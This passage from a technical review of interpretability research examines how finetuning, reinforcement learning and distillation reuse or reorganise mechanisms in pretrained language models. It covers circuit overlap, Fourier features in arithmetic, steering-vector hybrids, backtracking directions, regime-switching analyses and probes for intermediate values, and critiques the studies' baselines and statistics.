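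Part of the effect may be simpler than rerouting, because the 200 examples may mainly have taught the model to answer in chat format. Base models rarely answer questions correctly in that format. Following a hint is also not a multi-step algorithm. But comparing the models only in chat format would have suggested that finetuning built the mechanism, when the base model only needed a different prompt. The GPT-2 experiments on lists have the same weakness.

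### When the pretrained model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies had chosen tasks that pretrained models were already good at. They used five kinds of arithmetic problem, including sums, sequences and least common multiples. Depending on the task, their main model, Pythia-1.4B, solved between 16% and 40% of the problems before finetuning and between 79% and 100% after full finetuning.

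Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then compared circuits at successive points in training. Relative to their initial numbers, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers, most new components were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that finetuning reorganises the connections into a new circuit, and contrast this with the added heads that Prakash and colleagues found.

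This comparison favours their conclusion, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If the search were merely inconsistent about which weak connections to keep, connections would still seem to change more than components. Connections near the cutoff could also enter and leave the circuit repeatedly, adding to the count each time.

The circuits also reportedly reproduced most of the model's performance both before and after finetuning, but that performance was poor before finetuning. A circuit that reproduces a model with 18% accuracy may contain no working method for the task, so finding a circuit in the base model is not evidence that the mechanism was already there.

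An experiment with low-rank adaptation gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. The researchers gave more trainable weights to the five layers where connections had changed most. On sums and differences with numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On sequences, it was 92.2% compared with 81.7%, but on multiplication and division it hardly differed.

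They also finetuned on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Of the 1,000 most important connections for these problems, 470 were also among the 1,000 most important in the combined circuits for the separate operations. For comparison, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 357 with the one for multiplication and division. This suggests that the finetuned model partly reused the simpler circuits, but more than half of the important connections were different.

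### What pretraining contributes to addition

Pretraining may give a model useful representations without giving it a procedure that uses them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They finetuned the 48-layer GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. The same network trained on addition from random weights reached 94.44%.

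The finetuned model represents numbers partly through waves of different periods, known as Fourier features. A wave of period T assigns the number n the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

on a circle, so that numbers with the same remainder after division by T share a point. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. With T = 10, the number 15 is half a turn around the circle and 93 is three tenths of a turn. Together they make eight tenths, so the sum ends in 8. This does not distinguish 108 from 98 or 118, but waves with long periods show that the answer is somewhere near 108.

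To test whether the model used these features, the researchers removed short or long waves from the outputs of its layers. Removing long waves from the feedforward parts lowered accuracy to 36%, and the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing short waves from the attention parts lowered accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. The feedforward parts therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention helps determine its last digit.

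The network trained from random weights had no short waves and was often off by one. The pretrained models already had short waves in their number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at the input. To see how much these embeddings contributed, Zhou and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they repeated the training with frozen pretrained embeddings and random weights everywhere else, the model reached 100% with each of five random starts.

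In this last experiment, all the layers that do the adding started with random weights, so training must have built the addition procedure. Pretraining supplied only a suitable way to represent numbers. Comparing only the embeddings before and after training would have shown complete reuse and missed the new mechanism in the layers above them.

Larger pretrained models do seem to have a procedure for addition before finetuning. Given four solved examples and no finetuning, GPT-J and Phi-2 produced similar waves in their layers. Most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, which suggests that the models computed the last digit correctly but got the overall size wrong. Finetuning on addition may therefore build a procedure in some models and refine an existing one in others.

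Later work shows that clearer Fourier features alone do not explain an improvement. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model adds 6 (for June) and 4 using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions across all sums up to 96. Finetuning on sums up to 24 raised this overall accuracy to 71.9%.

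The features for the sum became much clearer after finetuning. Their fit to the ideal circles, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. A researcher with only these probe results would probably conclude that finetuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the finetuned model's clearer features into the base model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement from finetuning by instead copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. The features in the first test represented only the starting month and the number of months to add, so copying a clearer representation of the sum might have helped more. Even so, much of what finetuning changed lay outside the features the researchers had been tracking.

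Training the model only to bring these features closer to the ideal circles, with no feedback on its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3%, slightly higher than ordinary finetuning did. The features are therefore a useful training target, but this training must also have changed other things that the answers depend on.

### Reusing parts from a different task

Pretraining can help even when it doesn't teach the task or anything like human language. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on data generated from simple rules, such as matching nested brackets, repeating a sequence or removing duplicates (*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2025). They then finetuned the models on other tasks, such as sorting, addition and finding an item in a long sequence. To see which weights carried the benefit, they sometimes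 kept only the pretrained attention weights or only the pretrained feedforward weights and replaced the rest with random ones.

After pretraining on repetition, a model that kept all its weights reached 18.8% accuracy at finding an item, while one that kept only its attention weights reached 99.0%. The attention layers had learned something useful, but other inherited weights lowered accuracy. The feedforward weights were more useful for adding numbers with their digits reversed.

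Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention weights from a model that had learned to remove duplicates with feedforward weights from one that had learned to predict a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. After finetuning, the combined model scored between 80% and 99% on four tasks. Each model that used weights from only one source did poorly on at least one task, although results varied a lot between runs.

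Pretrained weights might have helped just because their sizes were suitable. To test this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared for addition and for finding an item, while sorting kept part of it. So the arrangement matters, especially for the first two tasks. The study measured only accuracy after finetuning and doesn't identify the mechanisms, but it shows that finetuning can reuse parts of a model without reusing a complete method for the task.

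### What counts as the same mechanism

The answer also depends on the measure. The results for Goat, one of the arithmetic models in the study of boxes, can be summarised in four ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of LLaMA's 72 heads that are also in Goat's circuit | nearly 100% |
| Heads in both circuits, as a share of all heads in either | at most 72 / 175 = 41% |
| Accuracy of LLaMA's circuit in Goat, as a share of Goat's accuracy | 89% |
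| Share of the improvement that LLaMA's circuit achieves in Goat | (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 44% |

The first and third results suggest that Goat reuses the old mechanism, while the second and fourth suggest that finetuning added a lot. All four are consistent with the finding that the added heads perform the same functions as the old ones.

Overlap is especially hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five models and measured overlap as in the second row of the table. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when found with the same method, while circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when found with two different methods. With one of these methods, disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage to a task as disabling its own.

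An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits before and after finetuning could therefore mean very little. To interpret it, a researcher needs to know how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated on the same model with new examples, and how much it overlaps with the circuit for an unrelated task. The problem is probably less serious for the box circuit, which consists of attention heads with tested roles, whereas the circuits Li and Subramani found shared mostly feedforward blocks. When they searched for individual neurons instead, the circuits were more specific to each task but varied greatly between examples.

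The two main circuit studies also differ in how well the base model could do the task. LLaMA named the right object 66% of the time, far above chance, and finetuning on other data enhanced its circuit. Pythia solved at most 40% of the arithmetic problems, and finetuning on those problems changed many connections. Models may plausibly reuse more of their existing mechanisms when they start with a working method. But the studies also used different models, training data and search methods, any of which could explain the contrast.

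A more controlled experiment comes from Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, who tested whether the late layers of a finetuned model work with the base model's earlier layers. Call the output of the early layers U and the late layers L, with the subscript B for the base model and D for its finetuned descendant. Y(U, L) is the model's score for the token that finetuning favours minus its score for an alternative. The experiment runs all four combinations and calculates

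C = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the finetuned late layers when they follow the finetuned early layers, and the second is their effect when they follow the base model's early layers. If C is near zero, the finetuned late layers work about equally well with both sets of early layers, as a thin addition would. If C is positive, they work better with the early layers that were finetuned with them.

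OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B finetuned on mathematics, fits the first pattern. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.43 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with its own. However, the late layers include everything from layer 19 of 32 onward, so finetuning could have added more than a thin wrapper. In five models finetuned to follow instructions, the late layers depended much more on their own early layers, with average effects of 0.76 with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with their own.

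Zhou then finetuned two base models to give answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version of the training data specified the format with ordinary instructions, and the other used meaningless codes that the model had to learn. The answers were identical in both versions, and the models learned to use the right format almost perfectly in each. But C was higher with the codes, by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs.

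When the base model already understood the request, finetuning could rely more on its existing early layers. When it had to learn a new code, the changes in the early and late layers depended more on each other. C was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes, so learning a new code did not always make the late layers depend on the new early ones. Choosing an output format is also much simpler than carrying out a hidden algorithm. But the experiment shows that what the base model already knows can affect how finetuning changes it, even when the resulting answers are the same.

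## What do reinforcement learning and distillation change in reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The two main ways to make one are reinforcement learning and distillation. Open-Reasoner-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

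Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes at least occasionally, whereas distillation can show it solutions it would never have written. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to reuse more of the base model. Accuracy with many attempts gives some support to this idea. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

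pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both are allowed many attempts, although other work found that trained models produced solutions the base model lacked. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dispute over whether finetuning on written solutions teaches new reasoning or only its outward form.

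Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, made the question easier to study by controlling which methods a model knew. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They first finetuned copies of the model on solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in a randomly chosen direction. Each copy solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations.

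They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. The copy that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned to work forwards when given the start and backwards when given the result. No new method appeared in any copy. When nine in ten training problems suited forward reasoning, nine in ten solutions used it. A method can therefore become much more common after training just because the model has learned where it helps.

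The experiment covers one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also classified only the written solutions. Testing whether reinforcement learning reuses a model's internal mechanisms in the same way requires examining those mechanisms directly.

### A hybrid of two models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They hypothesized that the base model can already carry out steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training teaches it when to do so. If so, a base model given the right cue at the right moment should perform almost as well as the reasoning model.

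They first sorted the trained model's sentences into types. To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs each vector from a few directions in a learned list. The lists they selected had only 5 to 15 directions, so each direction acted as a category of reasoning step.

Next they looked for a way to trigger each category in the base model. They ran both models on text written by the trained model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. For each category, they learned a steering vector, a direction that the experimenter adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. They chose the vectors that made the base model most likely to predict the trained model's next token at those points. A small extra network set how strongly to apply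 the vectors.

The hybrid then writes its own solution. At every token, both models predict what comes next. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder finds the category that is most active in the trained model, the matching steering vector goes into the base model, and the base model writes the token. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

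The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of math problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the average gap recovered across all three sets, both as percentages.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
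| R1-Distill-14B | distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | reinforcement | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

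Venhoff and colleagues report that hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The 11% figure matches the average only if it includes QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained first on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%.

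The percentages exaggerate the contrast for small models because the gaps differ so much. On MATH500, the 0.5B hybrid recovered nearly all of a gap of only 9 points, while the gap for R1-Distill-8B was 62 points. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 93.4% and the reinforcement-trained one 58.6%, although the researchers argue that the two kinds of model perform similarly at the same size. Those two models also came from different base models. The comparison is much fairer at 32 billion parameters, where both models began as Qwen2.5-32B and ended within two points of each other. At that size, the hybrid gained 20.7 points with reinforcement learning and 5.4 with distillation.

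### What the hybrid gets from the trained model

The hybrid needs the trained model at every token, so its accuracy doesn't measure what the base model can do alone. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, while the trained model would write 56. Their disagreement triggers a steering vector exactly where the base model is going wrong. Although the vector doesn't contain the number 56, its timing marks an error that the base model could not have flagged on its own.

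Venhoff and colleagues argue that the cues are too sparse to reveal answers, since the reinforcement-trained pairs steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. But sparse cues can still carry a lot of information. In a solution of 500 tokens with 25 steered positions, the choice of positions and of one of 15 categories at each could in principle carry more than 200 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only 10. The amount of steering therefore doesn't rule out that the hybrid encodes answers this way, though it is unlikely to because the same few vectors have to work for every problem.

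For each of the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, averaged over two problem sets. In control experiments, hybrids with random directions in place of the learned vectors did worse than the base models. Recovery was 20% to 28% with the learned vectors but randomly chosen categories, and with steering at random positions it was −8% for the smaller pair and 28% for the larger one. The gains therefore depend heavily on the trained model's choice of when and how to steer.

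These results support the claim that the base model can carry out much of the reasoning if something else supplies the timing. A stricter test would train a classifier to choose the moment and the category from the base model's activations alone. If that hybrid also did well, the base model would already contain the timing information, and training would only have had to connect it to the model's reasoning.

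The evidence that distillation installs new mechanisms is weaker, because it rests on steering's failure to recover the gap. The distilled model imitates R1's wording as well as its reasoning, and the steering vectors have to reproduce its exact next tokens. In the distilled pairs, 12% to 24% of tokens were steered, so the models disagreed more often, and some disagreements may have been only about style. A base model could also have a suitable mechanism that adding a single direction cannot trigger. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may explain part of the low recovery.

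### A direction that triggers backtracking

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking in more detail. Reasoning models backtrack when they abandon a line of reasoning and try another, often after writing "Wait". The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, one of the pairs for which the hybrid recovered nothing.

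They had the distilled model write 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran both models on this same text and calculated a steering vector for each at layer 10:

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation at comparable positions in all the text)

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions worked better than vectors from the moment of backtracking. The researchers added a multiple of v to the activations while a model was writing and measured how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

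The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a representation already in the base model.

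The similarity by itself is modest evidence for this, because both vectors come from the same text and one model is a finetuned copy of the other. The difference in behaviour is more informative, because both models distinguish the text that precedes backtracking from other text, but only the distilled model backtracks in response. In terms of the accounts in the previous section, the input to the mechanism existed before distillation, and distillation either created the response to that input or connected the input to an existing response.

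The base model's vector does not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". When the researchers projected it directly onto the output vocabulary, it did not favour backtracking words. It affected the distilled model much more than vectors for deduction or for setting up a problem did. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait" somewhat, so part of the response may be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

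The direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is active throughout the text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes absent where it does. Unlike the values in earlier sections, which a probe could decode but the model did not use, this direction affects the model's behaviour but hardly predicts it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, which would explain why moderate steering worked but weak steering did not. It is also possible that strong steering produces a state that rarely occurs in normal use. Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof.

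### Does a probe read progress or labels?

A shared representation may also record how far a solution has progressed. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version (Instruct) and DeepSeek's distilled version. They asked each model to solve school mathematics problems and label the start of each step "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the token just before each label and trained linear probes to tell each step number from the others.

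The probes worked in all three models, and a probe trained on one model usually worked on another, with accuracy above 0.90 at the best layer for nearly every combination. Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model already has this organisation and that distillation mainly changes how early in the network the end of the reasoning becomes readable. At layer 0, a probe identified the position before the final answer with an accuracy above 0.99 in the distilled model, compared with 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in Instruct. Steps 3 to 5 were harder to separate in the distilled model than in the other two, though probes for them still reached 0.90.

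The first-layer results need a simpler explanation than progress in reasoning, because an activation there contains little beyond the token itself. A probe that succeeds at this layer is probably detecting which token comes before the label. The distilled model may just use more consistent punctuation before its final answer. Similarly, the token before "Step 1:" is normally the end of the prompt, which explains why probes identify this step almost perfectly at every layer in every model.

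Accuracy is also misleading for the later steps. Every solution with a step 5 also has steps 1 to 4, so a rule that always answers "not step 5" is right at least 80% of the time on a set that contains all of them. For step 4, the equivalent rule is right at least 75% of the time. The transfer accuracies for steps 4 and 5 range from 0.77 to 0.89 when averaged over layers instead of taken at the best layer. The researchers state that the layer averages also mostly exceed 0.90, but their table shows this for only 17 of 36 combinations, and 12 of those 17 concern steps 1 and 2. The macro-averaged F1 score that Hou and colleagues used would have been more informative.

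The step labels in the text could also explain the probes' accuracy, since a model that has written "Step 3:" can find the next number by adding 1 to the last, without representing how much of the problem it has solved. To test this, the researchers gave Instruct a prompt that didn't require any format. It still used "Step" labels in 64.5% of its responses, but wrote the rest as paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block. Probes trained on the labelled steps reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 on these responses at their best layers, and at least 0.84 on those without "Step" labels. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59.

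This control shows that the probes don't need the word "Step". They could still be tracking the number of paragraphs or sentences, or the distance from the prompt, all of which increase as a solution goes on. The shuffled-label baseline is also easy to beat. The researchers weighted the rare and common classes equally in training, so a probe trained on shuffled labels doesn't default to the common answer, and it scores well below the 75% to 80% it would get by always answering "no". A better test would insert a paragraph that makes no progress, such as a restatement of the question, and check whether the decoded step number still goes up.

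Another result suggests that the shared structure reveals little about the quality of the reasoning. A separate classifier predicted from Instruct's activations late in a solution whether the answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.87. On the same kind of problem in free format, its AUC fell to 0.60. Information about the place in the sequence therefore carried over between formats much better than information about correctness.

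### Switching between modes of reasoning

Two models can share representations and still move through them in a different order. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared this movement in four pairs of models. Three of the trained models were distilled from R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence of a solution and compressed it to a short vector z. They then fitted a switching model, in which the solution is always in one of K hidden regimes, each with its own rule for the next vector:

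z_(t+1) = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here s is the current regime, and the table T gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other. One regime might cover calculation and another self-checking. The researchers chose K with a standard criterion that weighs the fit against the number of parameters.

They report that the transition structure became more distinct in all four pairs. Their score for this is the average distance between the rows of T and completely random switching:

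TVD = (1/K) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |Tᵢⱼ − 1/K|

Other measures changed less consistently. Persistence, the share of sentences in the same regime as the previous sentence, barely changed in two pairs. The table shows the averages before and after training.

| Pair | Regimes in use | Persistence | TVD | Persistence − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
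| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, nearly matches the TVD scores because TVD equals persistence minus 1/K whenever staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than under random switching. The apparently consistent result therefore combines two different changes. In the Llama and 32B pairs, the main change was higher persistence, while in the two smaller Qwen pairs the number of regimes used about doubled and persistence stayed the same.

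More regimes give a model more opportunities to switch, so persistence is easier to compare when the number of regimes (K) is fixed. In one control, Harrasse and colleagues used five regimes for every model in the three distilled pairs. Persistence was higher in the distilled model for all three pairs on all four problem sets. Qwen-1.5B's persistence on school mathematics, for example, was 0.57 before distillation and 0.83 after.

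The researchers repeated the analysis on problems that both models solved. The average number of consecutive sentences in one regime still rose from 2.2 to 4.7 for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B, so correctness alone does not explain the increase. Shuffling the sentences made the increase much smaller, which shows that it depends on their order.

None of these controls removes the main confound, which is that each model was measured on its own text. Reasoning models write long stretches of self-checking, and the regimes partly reflect the kind of text being written. In the distilled Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. A model that writes five checking sentences in a row will tend to stay in that regime for all five, even if the base model would represent the same sentences in the same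 way. Longer solutions also supply more data, which can increase the number of regimes selected under the criterion.

To test whether the regimes affect reasoning, Harrasse and colleagues nudged two base models towards the transitions of their distilled versions. They used problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts. With nudging, Qwen-1.5B solved up to 60% of them in eight new attempts. The base model's reported score is zero only because the researchers selected problems it had failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of solving it in eight new attempts without nudging. The experiment needed fresh attempts without nudging as a baseline.

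### Circuits after reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning

Three studies have compared how training affects circuits. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for circuits in Qwen models before, during and after training on mathematics. Distillation kept about two thirds of the base circuit's attention heads and all its feedforward blocks, but added many new heads. Supervised finetuning on written solutions also added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem, added only a few heads, and these came and went during training.

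This fits the contrast that Venhoff and colleagues drew, but the evidence that the new heads carry out reasoning is mixed. Removing some of them from the 1.5B distilled model lowered its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7B model, removing such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The circuit search also contrasted the opening words of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the", so some of the new heads may reflect a style of writing.

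Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. Supervised finetuning preserved 52% of the attention heads in the original circuit, and reinforcement learning preserved 68%. Because the circuits are so large, much of this overlap would be expected by chance. After supervised finetuning, the circuit contained 46% of all the model's heads, so a random set of that size would include 46% of the original circuit on average. The corresponding figure for reinforcement learning is 51%. Reinforcement learning therefore exceeded chance by about 17 percentage points, while supervised finetuning exceeded it by only about 6 and so kept little of the original selection of heads by this measure.

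The cause of the difference is less clear. Rojas Nunez and colleagues state that they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model. If so, the reinforcement learning must have restored some of the lost heads instead of preserving them. They tested only one model and did not report how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated on it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of connections instead of counting attention heads. They compared four models of about seven billion parameters before and after further training, using only problems that both versions of a model solved. In the three models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, connections generally became stronger and activity spread more evenly across them. The fourth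 model, trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, did not show this pattern consistently.

For DeepSeek's mathematics model, average strength rose by 19% on one problem set with a typical setting but fell slightly on another set in three of four settings. All four starting models had already been through supervised finetuning, so Zhang and colleagues measured what later training adds, not the difference from a base model. Their result is compatible with Park and colleagues finding few new heads, since many existing connections can become stronger without new components joining the circuit.

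### Where "reused" and "reorganised" conflict

The four main comparisons all include Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, so their results for this pair can be set side by side.

| Study | What it measured | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Whether well-timed steering lets the base model match the distilled one | None of the gap recovered |
| Ward and colleagues | Whether the same direction triggers backtracking in both models | Only in the distilled model |
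| Sun and colleagues | Whether probes for the step number transfer | Mostly, at the best layer |
| Harrasse and colleagues | How each model's activations switch between regimes | Persistence rose from 0.70 to 0.82 |

Two studies that Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda both worked on have consistent measurements but interpret them differently. In both, the researchers steered the base model and failed to produce the distilled model's behaviour. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning models repurpose what the base model has, because the signal that precedes backtracking was already present in it. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, because the base model lacked the response to such signals. The result would count as reuse under Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability, which requires only that a value be readable, but as something new if the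 definition also required the model to act on the value.

Persistence and probe transfer are also compatible. A probe that detects step 3 in both models shows that they represent the step similarly, but it doesn't measure how long each model stays in one kind of reasoning or what it does next. A distilled model could use the base model's representations throughout, but in a different order.

Sun and colleagues conclude that distillation does not add new organisation, but Harrasse and colleagues report evidence that it does. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of R1's solutions and found that the number of regimes on MATH500 rose from two to nine within the first quarter of training. They infer from this that the structure does not come from pretraining. Elsewhere in the same paper, they conclude more mildly that finetuning reorganises a scaffold already present in the base model. When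 they applied a switching model fitted to the distilled model's activations to the base model, its predictive fit was on average 17% lower than that of the base model's own switching model. In the opposite direction the loss was 25%, so the base and distilled models shared much of their structure.

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by fitting the regimes and the step probes to both models' activations on the same solutions, some written by each model. If the two models switched regimes at the same points, distillation would have changed mainly what the model writes. If the distilled model still stayed longer in each regime, it would process the same text differently.

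The experiment should also include a model trained only by reinforcement learning, because none of the studies by Ward, Sun and Harrasse and their colleagues included one. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding whole solutions encourages persistence, since a coherent strategy is more likely to reach the right answer, but they could not test this explanation without such a model.

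## What happens inside when a model is trained to write its steps or to omit them?

Distilled models learn to write long solutions, while the copies of GPT-2 finetuned on lists had to answer immediately. Either kind of training can move a calculation between the written text and the activations, so researchers have to probe at the right time as well as in the right layer.

In the problem A = 3 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ?, the intermediate value is B = 6 and the answer is A = 9. A model could compute these values at any of three points.

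| When the model computes | Where B = 6 becomes readable | Where A = 9 becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| While reading the question | After "B = 2 + 4" in the question | By the end of the question |
| While writing its steps | Shortly before the model writes "B = 6" | Shortly before it writes "A = 9" |
| Only at the answer, with no written steps | In a middle layer at the token before the answer | In a later layer at the same token |

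Suppose a pretrained model computes an intermediate result, B, while reading a question, and finetuning then teaches it to write out every step. A probe at the end of the question may detect B less often, even though the model solves more problems. Training a model to omit its steps could make the probe detect B more often. A study that probed only the end of the question would report that the model had lost or gained an ability when the calculation had only moved into or out of the written steps.

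### Sub-answers in a written solution

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) measured this timing on problems of the same form in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Yi 1.5. The models were given three solved examples in the prompt instead of being finetuned. The solutions repeat each equation before giving its result, as in "B = 2 + 3, B = 5". With these examples, nearly all the models solved almost every problem.

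The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no arithmetic expressions shared between the two sets. The table shows the best accuracy (in percent) at any position before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, and the best at any position after.

| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Before writing | While writing |
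|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.9 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.2 | 100 |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
| | B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |

Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe can predict it with more than 90% accuracy. By this standard, the models computed no values while reading the problem and computed each one a few tokens before writing it. The evidence that they had not computed the final answer, A, while reading is strong. On the two-step problem, the probe's accuracy for A is exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit.

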